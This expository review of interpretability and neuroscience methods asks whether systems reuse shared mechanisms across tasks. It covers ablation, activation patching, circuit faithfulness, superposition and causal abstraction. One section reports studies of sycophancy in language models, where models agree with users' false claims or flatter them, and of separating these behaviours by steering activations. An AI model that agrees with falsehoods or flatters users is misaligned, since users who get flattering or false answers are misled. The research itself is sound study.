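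An animal's **history** matters both over months of training, as Arlt and colleagues found, and from one trial to the next. Animals get tired, lose interest or improve during a session. If an experimenter tests one context in the morning and the other in the afternoon, a gradual change in the animal can look like a difference between contexts in what the silenced part does. The usual statistical tests assume that each measurement is independent of the last. Caie and Blohm (2024) point out in *History-dependence shapes causal inference of brain-behaviour relationships* that two unrelated quantities that each drift at random will often appear correlated, and that longer recordings make a false positive more likely.

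Mixing silenced and control trials at random, in both contexts, controls for most slow drift. To control for longer histories, researchers can randomly assign animals to different training before testing them on the same task. Neither precaution is enough if the effect of a perturbation outlasts the trial. A burst from C2 keeps the cilia beating for about 30 seconds, so if trials were 10 seconds apart, it would still affect the next few control trials. Caie and Blohm argue that an intervention is guaranteed to remove spurious correlations only if researchers know how its effects unfold over time and those effects stay the same. Researchers seldom know this in advance, but they can compare control trials that follow a perturbation with control trials that follow another control trial, separately in each context. They can then lengthen the gap between trials until the two match.

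## Shared parts across tasks in artificial neural networks

Researchers can pause an artificial neural network at any step, read every number in it, change one and let the run continue. Each run starts afresh, so they can repeat the same input as often as they like and vary only the part they are testing. This avoids some problems of animal experiments, such as light spreading through tissue, animals tiring and effects outlasting a trial. But researchers still have to decide how much two tasks must share before the tasks count as using the same mechanism.

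### Changing one part of a network

A network consists of **units**. Each unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, and passes on a result. The **activation** of a unit or a larger component is its output for a particular input. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed while researchers study the network, but the activations change with the input.

Most recent work on shared parts concerns language models, which predict the next word (or piece of a word) in a text. Nearly all have two kinds of component, stacked in layers. At each word, an **attention head** gives weight to (or "attends to") some of the earlier words and copies information from them. An **MLP** (multilayer perceptron) is a block of units that processes each position in the text separately. Every component adds its output to a running total, which later components take as input. The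 model turns the final total into a score for each possible next word.

**Ablation** removes a part's contribution. The simplest way is to set its activation to zero, but this can be misleading. If an activation normally lies between 8 and 12, a zero gives later parts an input unlike any they received in training. The model may then fail even if the part contributed nothing specific to the task. Replacing the activation with its average, 10, disrupts the later parts less.

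**Activation patching** copies an activation from one run into another. For example, a model might complete "When Ann and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a ball to" with "Ann", but answer "Tom" if Ann gives the ball. A researcher can run the model on the first sentence while replacing one attention head's activation with the one from the second. If the score for "Tom" rises relative to "Ann", the head carries information that affects the choice. The head might affect the scores directly or through later heads, so researchers also use path patching, which lets the change travel along only one route by holding the other later components at their original values. Interchange interventions, which test whether a network follows a particular algorithm, use the same kind of copying.

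Researchers can perturb every part of a system and still fail to explain it, as Jonas and Kording found with their simulated chip. To rule out compensation, they would also have to remove parts in combination. A model with 144 attention heads has 10,296 pairs of heads and about 2 × 10<sup>43</sup> possible combinations, so nobody can test every combination.

### Finding and comparing circuits

A **circuit** is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers say accounts for a behaviour. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) describes how to find one. Researchers choose a task, pairs of inputs that call for different answers, and a measure of success. If the task is to make a verb agree with its subject, the clean input might be "The letters in the drawer" and the corrupted input "The letter in the drawer". The measure might be the probability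 of "are" minus that of "is". Researchers then run the model on the clean input, replace the activation of one connection at a time with its activation from the corrupted run, and keep the connections whose replacement changes the measure most.

The circuit is **faithful** if the model behaves as before when everything outside the circuit carries corrupted activations. Let m be the whole model's score on clean inputs, m<sub>0</sub> its score on corrupted inputs, and m<sub>C</sub> its score on clean inputs with only the circuit intact. Then:

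faithfulness = (m<sub>C</sub> − m<sub>0</sub>) ÷ (m − m<sub>0</sub>)

If m is 0.8, m<sub>0</sub> is −0.7 and m<sub>C</sub> is 0.6, the faithfulness is 1.3 ÷ 1.5, or about 0.87. Hanna and colleagues looked for small circuits that reached at least 0.85, so their circuits could leave some of the behaviour unexplained.

GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI, has 32,491 connections, so patching each one is slow. A faster method multiplies the difference between a connection's two activations by the measure's slope, or how steeply it responds to a tiny change. This fails if the measure is flat at the clean activation but would respond to a larger change. Hanna and colleagues therefore averaged the slope at five points between the two inputs. The single-slope method had seemed reliable because its circuits shared many components with ones researchers had found by hand, but its circuits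 for subject–verb agreement were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 connections.

Researchers often compare the circuits for two tasks by calculating their overlap:

overlap = parts in both circuits ÷ parts in either circuit

If one circuit has 100 connections, another has 300 and they share 60, the overlap is 60 ÷ 340, or about 0.18. Even if the larger circuit contained all of the smaller one, the overlap would be only 0.33.

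A more direct test runs one task's circuit on the other task, with everything outside the circuit corrupted. Hanna and colleagues did this for nine tasks in GPT-2 Small. Overlap in components correlated strongly with success on the other task (0.86), mainly because circuits with almost no overlap failed and nearly identical ones succeeded. Moderate overlap predicted much less. The circuit for naming a thing's category ("gems" for diamonds) had an overlap of 0.58 with the circuit for naming a capital's country. The category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on capitals, but the capital circuit reached only 0.2 on categories. The circuits for two versions of a number-comparison task had a similar overlap, 0.64, and each did well on the other's task.

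Overlap can't reveal such an asymmetry, because it is the same in both directions. It also counts every part equally, although a circuit can fail because it lacks one crucial connection, such as the one from the input to the first MLP. In the cross-task test, a large circuit may do fairly well on many tasks just because it includes so much of the model, as the category circuit did. Even if a circuit can perform a second task on its own, the whole model may not normally use it for that task.

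### Units with several roles

Counting shared units can also mislead, because one unit may help represent several things. Suppose a network with two units represents "this word is a name" by the activations (0.7, 0.7) and "this word is plural" by (0.7, −0.7). Ablating either unit damages both features. But each pattern is a **direction** in the space of possible activations, and the two directions are at right angles, so a researcher can remove one without affecting the other.

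In **superposition**, a network represents more features than it has units. For example, two units can represent three features as the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which point to the corners of a triangle. A feature's reading, which estimates how strongly it is present, is the sum of each unit's activation times the matching number in the feature's direction. When only the first feature is present, its reading is 1 and the other two are −0.5. If the network treats negative readings as zero, it recovers the feature exactly. When the first two features are present together, their readings both fall to 0.5, so superposition works best when few features occur at once.

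Units like these are the artificial counterpart of the cells in visual area MT that respond to both motion and depth. They also complicate the MP criterion. If one task uses only the name direction and another uses only the plural direction, the tasks share every unit but neither direction. A researcher who compares units will count one mechanism, while one who compares directions will count two. Directions in superposition can't be separated cleanly either, because they overlap. Removing the first of the three directions also lowers the reading of each of the others from 1 to 0.75.

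*Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) uses ablation to test for shared parts in networks trained on the context-dependent decision task that Mante and colleagues gave their monkeys, and in networks trained on 11 other cognitive tasks. The method removes a group of directions, called a subspace, and measures how far accuracy falls on each of two tasks. The pairs range from tasks that require entirely different computations to tasks that share their core computation. The networks look more modular when researchers divide them into subspaces instead of single units.

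### Many tasks in one recurrent network

Neuroscientists had already looked for shared parts in smaller, recurrent networks, in which units send signals back to one another. The activity of such a network depends on its recent activity as well as its current input:

τ dr/dt = −r + f(Wr + W<sub>in</sub>u + b)

Here r is the list of activations, u is the input, b is a constant input and τ sets how fast the network responds. W and W<sub>in</sub> contain the connection strengths, and f turns each unit's total input into a response. The full version adds random noise. After training, only u differs between tasks, because the network's input includes a signal for the current task. A researcher could therefore describe the whole network as one mechanism with context as an input, like the box with the lamp.

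In 2019, Yang and colleagues trained a recurrent network on many tasks. According to *Compositional meta-learning through probabilistic task inference* (2025), one group of units was active across the tasks that required accumulating evidence, and another was active when the network produced a response. Later researchers have reused both the tasks and the design. *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions* describes a version with 256 recurrent units, which receives stimuli through two rings of 32 input units.

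Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, looked at how activity changes over time. A **dynamical motif** is a pattern of change that carries out a particular computation. For example, a network can remember a direction with a ring attractor, a ring of stable states with one state for each direction. The activity stays wherever the input leaves it on the ring, like a marble in a level circular groove. *Center-Manifold Reduction of Learning at Bifurcations* (2026) reports Driscoll and colleagues' finding that tasks which require remembering a continuous quantity can share one ring attractor. Networks also learned a new task much faster if it relied on a motif they had already learned. That is good evidence that the motif is useful to the network, and not just a convenient description of its activity. (In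 monkeys, Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2025), in *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*, likewise found the same subspaces at work in several tasks.)

Similar activity doesn't guarantee similar causes, however. *Disentangling Computation in Multi-Task Neural Networks with the Green's Operator* (2026) gives an example of two networks whose activity is identical although only one has a connection from y to x. A simpler version has two rules, which apply at every step:

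new x = 0.9x + ky

new y = 0.8y

If x starts at 1 and y at 0, y stays at 0, so x goes from 1 to 0.9 to 0.81 whatever the value of k. A recording would therefore look the same whether k is 0 or 0.5. If a researcher sets y to 1, the next value of x will be 0.5 higher if k is 0.5 and unaffected if k is 0.

The same study then traced how small disturbances spread through a 256-unit network trained on the 15 tasks that Driscoll and colleagues used. The effects stayed comparatively local in tasks that called for an immediate reaction, but travelled along pathways that spanned the delay in memory tasks. Comparing these responses between tasks shows whether disturbances spread along similar routes, which comparing activity alone could miss.

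### Component reuse in GPT-2

In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) asked whether a language model uses the same circuit for two tasks that look unrelated. The first task was to complete sentences like the one about Ann and Tom, for which Wang and colleagues had found a circuit in GPT-2 Small. Merullo and colleagues found much the same circuit in the larger GPT-2 Medium. Some heads detect that "Tom" occurs twice, and "inhibition" heads then steer later "mover" heads away from the repeated name, so that they copy the other one.

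In the second task, the model was given a description of three objects of different colours, followed by a question about the colour of one of them. As in the first task, some heads detected a repeated word, here the object's name. "Content gatherer" heads then directed the mover heads towards the right colour, instead of away from the wrong ones. When the researchers blocked these heads' access to the question, accuracy fell from 49.6% to 35%, about what guessing among three colours would give. Blocking three random heads from the same layers barely changed accuracy, which was 49.9%.

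The two circuits had 25 heads in common. Another four worked only in the name task and three only in the colour task, so the overlap was 25 ÷ 32, or 78%. This figure depends on the cutoff, since Merullo and colleagues counted only the 2% of heads with the largest effects at each stage. They acknowledge that they have no exact way to measure overlap.

They then tested whether the missing part of the name circuit would work in the colour task. They forced the three inhibition heads, and one head that lowers the score of whatever it attends to, to attend to the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7% when they changed all four heads, 81.5% when they changed only the inhibition heads, and 78.1% when they changed only the other head.

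The gain in accuracy is less impressive than it seems, because the researchers used the right answers to decide where the heads should attend. The effect on the mover heads is more informative. Their attention to the wrong colours fell by 8.7 percentage points on average, as expected from the name circuit. This shows that the link from inhibition heads to mover heads can work in both tasks, but not that the model normally uses it in both. Without the intervention, the inhibition heads spread their attention over all the colours and slightly harmed performance. Under the MP criterion, the model seems to reuse many components in two different arrangements.

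### One circuit on altered prompts

In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested a variant of the name task on which the supposed algorithm should fail. If the algorithm discards every repeated name and outputs the one left over, it has no answer when a second sentence says that Ann was happy, because both names then occur twice. GPT-2 Small still ranked the right name above the other about 89% of the time.

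Even more surprisingly, the original circuit outperformed the whole model. Nainani and colleagues measured performance as the score for the right name minus the score for the wrong one.

| Mentions of the right name | Whole model | Original circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The test itself caused this result. To isolate the circuit, researchers replace the activations on every path outside it with averages. In the original sentences only the wrong name occurs twice, so the circuit includes a path from that name's second occurrence to the heads that detect repetition, but no such path from the right name. The altered sentences also repeat the right name, but the averaging removed the signal of that repetition, so the circuit suppressed only the wrong name. A circuit can therefore pass a cross-task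 test for reasons unrelated to how the whole model performs the task.

Nainani and colleagues then looked for new circuits for the two kinds of altered sentence. Both circuits contained all 26 components and all 110 connections of the original. The circuit for sentences with two mentions of the right name had 10 more connections, and the one for three mentions had 20 more, so the original connections made up 92% and 85% of the totals. Both circuits had a faithfulness of about 0.77, which leaves nearly a quarter of the performance unexplained. The search began partly from the original circuit, which may have favoured reuse, although a separate check of every head found the same ones.

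More recent work divides the task more finely. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traces a separate circuit for each prompt and finds that the circuits for the name task cluster by prompt format. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) groups examples by their circuits without using task labels. In all three models it studies, every group contains examples of only one task. In GPT-2, three versions of the name task fall into separate groups, as do three versions of arithmetic in a Llama model (from Meta). Other groups combine several versions of a task.

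These results are compatible with Nainani and colleagues' finding. An 85% overlap in connections is high, but the remaining 15% may be enough for an algorithm to sort the prompts into groups. Whether the altered prompts use "the same circuit" therefore depends on how finely the circuits are compared.

### Grammar, reasoning and different languages

The largest comparison in this group tests an idea from neuroscience. Some researchers argue that the human brain has a language network separate from the regions for reasoning and other kinds of thought. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) looks for a similar division in artificial networks. It compares "formal" tasks, which concern the form of language, such as making a verb agree with its subject, with "functional" tasks, which use language for something else,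 such as recalling a capital city or keeping track of which object is in which box.

They found circuits for five tasks of each kind in five models of 2 to 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly weights), each from a different developer. These were the largest models their method could handle. Each circuit recovered at least 85% of the model's performance on its task. If the models had a language network, the circuits for formal tasks should overlap heavily with one another and very little with the circuits for other tasks.

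The median overlap in connections was 0.15 for pairs of formal tasks, 0.11 for pairs of functional tasks and 0.11 for mixed pairs. All three are well above chance, since two random circuits that each contained 2% of the connections would overlap by about 0.01. But circuit size also limits the overlap. The agreement circuit averaged 0.71% of a model's connections and the colour circuit 3%, so their overlap could not exceed 0.24 even if the colour circuit contained the whole agreement circuit.

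Much of the overlap came from connections between MLPs, and every circuit included all the MLPs in its model. Hanna and colleagues call this an MLP backbone. It may be only a background condition, like the heartbeat in a memory test. Leaving it out at least halved the size of the circuits but reduced the median overlap only from 0.11 to 0.10.

The cross-task tests gave more support for a division between formal and functional tasks. Median faithfulness was 0.11 when a formal circuit ran another formal task and 0.14 when a functional circuit ran another functional task, but only 0.01 and 0.05 when circuits ran tasks of the other type. A clustering analysis grouped all the formal tasks together, separate from the functional ones. The separation was clearer when the team built circuits from whole components or single neurons instead of connections.

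This is evidence that formal tasks have something in common, but not that they share most of a mechanism. A median of 0.11 means a typical formal circuit restored only about a tenth of the model's performance on another formal task. The researchers also point out that a circuit may score well because it leaves out parts that work against the task. They don't know whether the pattern would hold for other tasks or a different cut-off.

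Evidence about sharing across languages is weaker. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues identified a "core linguistic region", a set of parameters whose removal (by setting them to zero) harmed a model's abilities in many languages. Hanna and colleagues object that zeroing parameters can do damage unrelated to their role, and that nobody checked whether the harm was limited to language. Zeroing something like the MLP backbone might produce the same result.

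The 2026 study of prompt-specific circuits tested mGPT, a multilingual model, on the name task in several languages and found that the heads used some signals shared across languages and others specific to one. This suggests that neither "one circuit" nor "one circuit per language" is a good description. A cross-task test could show how much the shared signals contribute by taking two languages and running each one's circuit on prompts in the other.

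*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) took attention heads that affect answers to problems written in symbols and tested them on similar problems in ordinary language. The heads had some effect there too, which supports partial reuse. But both versions required a yes-or-no answer, so the shared heads might help combine the evidence or might only help produce the answer. A comparison between languages would also need to vary the form of the answer.

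### Sycophancy: one behaviour or several?

Researchers have also used these methods to ask whether a behaviour with one name is actually more than one behaviour. Language models often show **sycophancy**, which means agreeing with users too readily or flattering them. Some researchers treat this as one tendency, while others study agreement and flattery separately. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) tested whether the two are separate by changing activations inside the models.

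The researchers compared three behaviours. In sycophantic agreement, the model repeats a user's false claim, such as 9 + 5 = 13, even though it answers correctly when asked neutrally. In genuine agreement, it repeats a true claim. In sycophantic praise, it flatters the user, whether or not it agrees. For their main data, they used simple arithmetic problems and eight sets of factual questions, and varied the truth of the claim and the presence of praise independently.

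For each behaviour, they calculated a direction from the average activations:

direction = average with the behaviour − average without it

They then compared the directions by their cosine, which is 1 if two directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. In the early layers, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement had a cosine of about 0.99. This fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, then rose moderately after layer 30. The direction for praise stayed nearly at right angles to both, with a cosine below 0.2 in every layer. They found a similar pattern in several models, including Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters.

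To test whether the different directions also had separate effects, the researchers used steering, which changes a model's activations as it produces its answer. They added the directions for sycophantic agreement and praise to the running total of activations, and subtracted the direction for genuine agreement. The table gives the average change in the target behaviour across layers, in percentage points. The figure in brackets is the average of the larger side effect on the other two behaviours.

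| Model | Sycophantic agreement | Genuine agreement | Sycophantic praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 16.6 (1.0) | 8.7 (0.4) | 9.3 (0.4) |
| Qwen3-4B | 10.4 (1.5) | 4.1 (0.2) | 3.9 (0.0) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.1 (0.6) | 7.6 (2.2) | 38.8 (7.9) |

Steering had a clear and selective effect in 11% to 63% of layers, depending on the model and the behaviour. In Qwen3-30B, the effects remained selective after the researchers removed the directions for the other two behaviours, so overlap between the directions can't explain them.

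The results separate praise from agreement better than they separate the two kinds of agreement. Before steering, the models agreed with every true claim and almost no false ones. Genuine agreement was therefore already at its maximum and could not have risen, even if adding the direction for sycophantic agreement made a model more agreeable in general. Similarly, sycophantic agreement had almost no room to fall when the researchers suppressed genuine agreement. Praise and sycophantic agreement each had room to rise when the researchers increased the other, so the small side effects there are more convincing evidence that the two are separate.

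A harder set of 2,451 questions about common misconceptions gives a better test of sycophantic and genuine agreement. Before steering, Qwen3-30B agreed with the user's misinformation in 49.8% of its answers and with true claims in 6.2%. Steering sycophantic agreement changed that behaviour 4.5 times as much as it changed the most affected other behaviour. The same ratio for genuine agreement was 2.9. These results still favour a separation, but a less complete one.

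When users kept pressing a false belief in longer conversations, adding the direction for sycophantic agreement made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier on average, compared with 0.02 turns for genuine agreement. The directions were closer in how much they increased the number of times the model changed its position, at 0.14 and 0.10 per conversation. Neither direction affected praise. Vennemeyer and colleagues did not run a comparable test of naturally occurring flattery, and they looked only for directions in the running total, so they could have missed more complicated links.

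Even perfectly selective steering would not prove that praise and agreement come from entirely separate mechanisms. An earlier part of the model might respond to signs that a user wants approval and increase both. Steering later activations would bypass that common cause, just as someone can adjust a hair dryer's fan and coil independently although both draw power through one switch. Earlier researchers changed "sycophancy" with a single direction, which might suggest a common cause. Vennemeyer and colleagues instead explain that a direction calculated from mixed examples can contain some of each behaviour's direction and so change both.

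Whichever explanation is right, a developer who reduces flattery by suppressing its direction can't assume that the model will also stop agreeing with false claims, and should measure both behaviours.

*Sycophantic Praise* (2026), a later study with the same first author, instead treats praise and "social sycophancy" as expressions of one tendency to flatter and affirm. Social sycophancy includes validating users' feelings and accepting how they frame a problem. On this view, praise and social sycophancy differ mainly in how explicit they are. Researchers could test this by steering each behaviour and measuring the other, starting from conversations where both have room to increase or decrease.

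## Whether a neural network runs one algorithm or several

Researchers can know which parts of a network two tasks share without knowing what those parts compute. A network could use the same units to carry out two different algorithms (series of steps that turn an input into an output). It could also do one task with one algorithm on some inputs and another on the rest. If both algorithms give the right answer, nobody could tell from the answers alone that the network uses two.

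### Swapping states between runs

**Causal abstraction** is a theory of when a network implements an algorithm. Each intermediate value in the algorithm has to correspond to some state inside the network, and changing that state has to affect the output in the same way as changing the value in the algorithm. Researchers usually test this with an **interchange intervention**, which copies the relevant state from a run on one input (the "source") into a run on another (the "base"). *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), by Atticus Geiger and colleagues, used these interventions to study how networks judge the logical relation between two sentences.

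Suppose a network adds three numbers, a + b + c. It might add a and b first, or b and c first. Given the base input (1, 2, 3), it answers 6 either way. The two algorithms differ when the intermediate sum in this run is replaced with the one from a run on a source input, (4, 5, 7). The answer should then be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12 if the network adds a and b first, and 1 + 5 + 7 = 13 if it adds b and c first.

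| Algorithm | State swapped in from the source | Number left from the base | Predicted output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a and b first | a + b = 9 | c = 3 | 12 |
| Add b and c first | b + c = 12 | a = 1 | 13 |

One correct prediction could be a coincidence, so researchers repeat the swap with many pairs of inputs:

interchange-intervention accuracy = swaps that give the predicted output ÷ all swaps

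Researchers also have to find the state that holds the value. Networks often spread a value over many units, so researchers swap the activity along one direction and leave the rest unchanged. For example, suppose two units have activations (3, 1) on the base input and (5, 7) on the source input, and the network represents a + b along the direction (0.6, 0.8). The reading along that direction is 2.6 on the base and 8.6 on the source. Moving the base state along the direction by the difference of 6 gives (3, 1) + 6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (6.6, 5.8). The new state has the source's reading of 8.6, and its reading at right angles to the direction is the same as before.

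Researchers don't know the right directions in advance, so **distributed alignment search** adjusts them to make swaps produce the outputs that the algorithm predicts as often as possible. The search is optimized for the result that researchers hope to find, which becomes a problem if the search has too much freedom.

### When the route depends on the input

Now suppose a network adds a and b first if b is even, and b and c first if b is odd. It stores the first sum in one place and the left-over number in another, then adds the two. The base (1, 2, 3) has an even b, so its left-over number is 3. The source (4, 5, 7) has an odd b, so its stored sum is 12. Replacing the base's stored sum with the source's gives 12 + 3 = 15, which neither algorithm predicts.

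If a, b and c are whole numbers from 1 to 10 and the researcher swaps between random pairs, each algorithm predicts about 32% of the results correctly. In a quarter of the pairs, b is even in both inputs, and the algorithm that adds a and b first predicts all of these results. Its other correct predictions are coincidences. The same is true of the other algorithm when b is odd in both inputs. A researcher who looked only at the averages might reject both algorithms, although each is always correct within its own set of inputs.

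This network could still have a single mechanism, because the rule about even numbers could be a step in one longer algorithm, like the switch in the box with the lamp. Both routes give the same answers, so the MP criterion doesn't split the phenomenon, and this would be multiple realisation.

The 2021 work already looked for groups of inputs on which an algorithm described the network. It linked two examples if swaps in both directions succeeded, then searched for the largest set in which every example was linked to every other. This rule is strict because a single failed swap keeps two examples out of the same set.

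Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, allowed some failures and let the algorithm differ between inputs. They trained GPT-2 Small until it could add three numbers from 1 to 10 without error, then tested each layer. Up to layer 4, they could find a separate state for each number. By layer 11, they could find only the total. In between, every partial sum had an intermediate accuracy. The sum of the first two numbers had the highest, probably because GPT-2 reads from left to right and processes the second number without access to the third.

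For layer 7, the researchers assigned each of the 1,000 possible inputs to one of several candidate models, so that swaps within each group reached a chosen accuracy. Inputs that fitted none of the candidates went to a "trivial" model, in which the network computes the total by some unspecified method. Because this model is always right but explains nothing, they measured the strength of an explanation by the share of inputs assigned to the other models.

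Combinations of models covered more inputs than single models when the required accuracy was 90% or more, but single models did just as well at 80%. A second task, evaluating logical expressions, had only 64 possible inputs. With no failed swaps allowed, one combination covered 75% of them, while its component models each covered half or less. Another combination covered 88%, while each of its components covered less than half.

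These results are weaker evidence for several algorithms than they seem. Most of the combinations that Pîslar and colleagues describe pair a model in which one number is still separate with a model in which the network has already added that number to another. These could be two stages of one algorithm. If the network adds the first two numbers by layer 6 on some inputs and by layer 8 on others, layer 7 will look like a mixture even though the order of steps never changes. Comparing the groups across several layers would help distinguish the two possibilities.

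The researchers also sorted the inputs by the results of the swaps, and having more models to choose from makes a good fit easier to find. A rule that predicted in advance which group an input belonged to, such as "b is even", would be much more convincing. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) take a step towards this by dividing inputs into those a proposed algorithm explains well and those it doesn't, then looking for what distinguishes the two groups.

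### Several retrieval mechanisms at once

A network might also combine several methods on every input. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) studied how language models answer questions such as "Who loves pie?" after reading a list of who loves what. Earlier work suggested that a model finds the position of the relevant clause in the list and retrieves the answer from there, but that work mostly used short lists or explained only part of the model's behaviour on longer ones.

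The team considered three mechanisms. A positional mechanism retrieves whatever is in, say, the second clause. A lexical mechanism looks for the clause that contains the word in the question, such as "pie". A reflexive mechanism uses a pointer to the answer itself, which an earlier step has set up. These models can pass information only from earlier words to later ones. In "Tim loves tea", the model can't carry "tea" back to "Tim", so it needs another way, such as this pointer, to answer "Who loves tea?"

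In ordinary sentences all three mechanisms give the same answer. To separate them, the team built pairs of inputs, a base and a source, so that copying the model's state from the source into the base would make each mechanism point to a different word. In the base, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the source, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The researchers copied the state at the last word of the source, just before the model retrieves its answer.

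| What the copied state carries | Where it leads in the base | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Position: the second clause | Joe loves jam | jam |
| Word in the question: Ann | Ann loves ale | ale |
| Pointer to the source's answer: pie | Pete loves pie | pie |

With 20 clauses, the positional mechanism determined the answer when it pointed to the start or end of the list, but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. Many of the other answers came from clauses near the right position, as if the positional signal were only approximate. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms had more influence in the middle. The lexical one dominated when the answer was the last item in its clause, and the reflexive one when it was the first. The team found this pattern in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

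Copying a pointer to "pie" has the same effect as copying the word "pie", so the team tested for the pointer separately, using a source whose answer, "cod", didn't appear in the base. Copying the state before retrieval did not make the model answer "cod", presumably because the pointer had nothing to point to. Copying the state one layer later did, so the model could give an answer that wasn't in its list.

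Gur-Arieh and colleagues then predicted the score for each clause i by adding the three contributions:

score(i) = w<sub>P</sub> × N(i; P, σ²) + w<sub>L</sub> × [i = L] + w<sub>R</sub> × [i = R]

P, L and R are the clauses that the three mechanisms point to. N is a bell curve centred on P, whose width σ depends on the position. Each bracket is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The weights w<sub>L</sub> and w<sub>R</sub> also depend on which clause the mechanism points to. In one of the models, the similarity between predicted and actual probabilities averaged 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. The older account, in which the model picks out one exact position, scored 0.44, which is worse than the 0.50 for treating every clause as equally likely.

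Much of the improvement came from blurring the position rather than from adding mechanisms. A bell curve alone scored 0.69 when the answer came first in its clause, 0.84 when it came second and 0.74 when it came third. The extra mechanisms still mattered. When the answer came first, removing the reflexive term lowered the score from 0.95 to 0.69, while removing the lexical term lowered it only to 0.94.

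The mixture also changed with context. As the team added filler text between the clauses, the lexical mechanism lost influence and the positional one became less precise. But the experiment measures which signal the model follows when the three conflict, and they normally point to the same answer. It doesn't show how badly the model would do on ordinary text without one of them.

Whether these are three mechanisms or one depends on the level of detail in the description. All three signals are present in the same state at the same word, and they interact. For example, the lexical signal becomes stronger when it points close to the positional one and weaker when it points close to the reflexive one. In a less detailed description, the model has one retrieval mechanism that uses three signals, and a change of position only alters their weights, which is a change of mode. A more detailed description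 would say that the model retrieves answers in three ways. If a signal had no influence at all in some contexts, that would be a better reason to say that the mechanism differed in kind.

### Several explanations for one network

In these experiments, different methods matter on different inputs, or several contribute to the same answer. A separate problem arises when incompatible algorithms fit the same network on the same inputs equally well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in networks small enough to search almost completely.

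The researchers' first network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. By removing different sets of units and connections, they found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then tried to interpret each unit in a circuit as a logic gate, and found 45,543 consistent interpretations in total, an average of about 536 per circuit.

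One unit can have two interpretations that both fit every activation. Suppose its activation is 0 if neither input is on, 1 if one is on and 2 if both are. Someone who reads anything above 0.5 as "yes" will call the unit an OR gate, but someone who sets the threshold at 1.5 will call it an AND gate.

The large total exaggerates the problem, since two circuits count as different even if one just has an extra connection. The interpretations of the circuits also only had to match the activations, which is a weaker requirement than predicting the effects of swaps. But Méloux and colleagues also ran the swaps, testing two algorithms for XOR. Both achieved perfect accuracy, and together they fitted the network in 159 ways.

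Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings that passed the swap test rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one such mapping. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates. These are toy networks, and nobody has counted the explanations for a large language model.

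Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give an example in which two algorithms are different descriptions of the same system. Both decide whether two pairs of numbers are alike in being equal or unequal. The first algorithm checks each pair separately, then compares the results:

- B<sub>1</sub> = whether the first pair is equal
- B<sub>2</sub> = whether the second pair is equal
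- answer = whether B<sub>1</sub> and B<sub>2</sub> agree

The second computes the answer directly:

- D<sub>1</sub> = whether the first pair is equal
- D<sub>2</sub> = whether the two pairs are alike
- answer = D<sub>2</sub>

D<sub>1</sub> and D<sub>2</sub> determine B<sub>2</sub>, because the second pair is equal exactly when D<sub>1</sub> and D<sub>2</sub> agree. The two algorithms differ only in what it means to change one value by itself. Changing B<sub>1</sub> while keeping B<sub>2</sub> fixed reverses the answer, but changing D<sub>1</sub> while keeping D<sub>2</sub> fixed does not change the answer. Researchers who can make both kinds of change in a network will therefore find both algorithms, and will have to decide which changes are basic.

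*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that even if a network and an algorithm agree under every corresponding intervention, this may not show where the network represents each of the algorithm's values. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) adds that two causal models can have more than one valid mapping between them.

Méloux and colleagues doubt that preferring the simplest explanation would solve the problem, because it seems arbitrary to reject a completely different algorithm just because it uses one more unit. They suggest stricter tests, such as requiring an explanation to account for all of a network's states and to justify leaving any part out. They also consider the pragmatic reply that an explanation only has to help people predict or control what the network does. On that view, having two explanations that do this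 equally well is not a problem.

The pragmatic reply is reasonable for someone who only wants to change the network's output, but it is less helpful for deciding whether the network uses the same algorithm in two contexts. A researcher might fit algorithm A in the first context and algorithm B in the second, and conclude that the network switches between them, even though either algorithm would have fitted both contexts. Researchers should test every candidate algorithm in every context before claiming that the network switches.

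### When the mapping does the work

The swap test also becomes too easy to pass if researchers allow any mapping between the network and the algorithm. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under certain assumptions, any network can be mapped onto any algorithm for the same task. The main assumptions are that the network does the task correctly, that each input produces a different state in every layer, and that, for each possible output, every layer has some state that leads to it.

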